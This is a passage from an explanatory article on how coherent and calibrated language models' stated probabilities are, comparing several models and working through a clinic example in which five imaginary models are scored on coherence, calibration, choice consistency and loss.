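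The researchers compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev 1.13, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. The probabilities a model gives to a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen's were off by 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities, and by 0.293 when the researchers used the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" as the next word. With the second method, Qwen gave less than 0.5 to both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. So the result of a coherence test may depend as much on how the researchers obtained the probabilities as on the model.

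Jev did worse when there were more than two possibilities. Its probabilities for the three labels, which should also add up to 1, came to 1.14 on average.

Recent models differ in how coherent they are. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models from late 2026 on a harder problem, where the answer depends on something the model has to infer. Suppose a model thinks a news source is careful with probability 0.6, and that a report is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it isn't. Its probability that the report is true should then be

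$$0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.5=0.74.$$

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared the direct answer with the calculated one. The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Grok 4.7 came next, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

Some of the gaps were noise. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's mostly changed at random when Potash reworded the question, so averaging several answers would reduce them. More of Gemini's gaps stayed the same across wordings, which suggests that its judgments really conflicted.

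In every model, less coherent answers also tended to be less accurate. This is partly unavoidable, because when two answers to the same question disagree, at least one must be wrong. But coherent answers could be wrong too. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were on average 0.34 from the truth in log-odds, about four times the average gap between its own two answers. Near a probability of 0.5, an error of that size is about 8 percentage points. Li and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that always gives each of the three labels a probability of 1/3 and each label's negation 2/3. Such a model is perfectly coherent but provides no information about any of the texts.

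A model can pass one test of consistency and fail another. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The models rated two events together as more probable than one of them alone in at most 10% of cases. But when the evidence for something got stronger, their probabilities failed to move steadily in the right direction in 27% to 47% of cases. This second failure doesn't strictly violate the laws of probability, since a strange enough prior could justify it. Yamin and colleagues also found that the models whose choices best fitted their stated probabilities weren't necessarily the most coherent.

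### Five models that pass different tests

A model can have some of these properties without the others, in almost any combination: coherence, calibration, choices that fit its stated probabilities, and low losses. The clinic described earlier has two equally large groups of patients, with true probabilities of disease of 0.05 and 0.25. With the usual losses of 9 and 1, the best policy is to treat only the second group. Here are five imaginary models that could advise the clinic.

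| Model | Stated probabilities of disease | Treats | Coherent? | Calibrated? | Choices fit stated probabilities? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 and 0.15 | Everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.85 |
| B | 0.02 and 0.08 | No one | Yes | No | Yes | 1.35 |
| C | 0.02 and 0.08 | Second group | Yes | No | No | 0.60 |
| D | 0.05 and 0.25 | No one | Yes | Yes | No | 1.35 |
| E | 0.05 and 0.25 | Second group | No | Yes | Yes | 0.60 |

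Model E is incoherent because, when asked separately for the probability that a patient is healthy, it always gives 0.9. The other models' probabilities of disease and health add up to 1.

A coherence test would flag only model E. Its contradiction does no harm here because its decisions don't use the second number, but it could cause trouble if someone asked the question the other way round.

To check a model's choices against its stated probabilities, we need to know the losses but not who is sick. Models A, B and E pass this check, so their actions are Bayes-optimal if the stated probabilities are their beliefs. This includes B, even though its loss is tied for the highest in the table.

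Checking calibration requires outcomes for many patients. Good calibration shows that the probabilities from A, D and E can be taken at face value on average, but it doesn't show that they distinguish between patients or that the model will use them well.

The average loss shows which model to use for this decision, if there are enough patients to measure it reliably, but not what is wrong with the others. Models B and D have the same loss for different reasons. If the clinic took only the stated probabilities and applied the threshold of 0.1 itself, D's loss would fall from 1.35 to 0.60, while B's would stay at 1.35. Doing the same with model C would raise its loss from 0.60 to 1.35, because its choices are better than the ones its stated probabilities would lead to.
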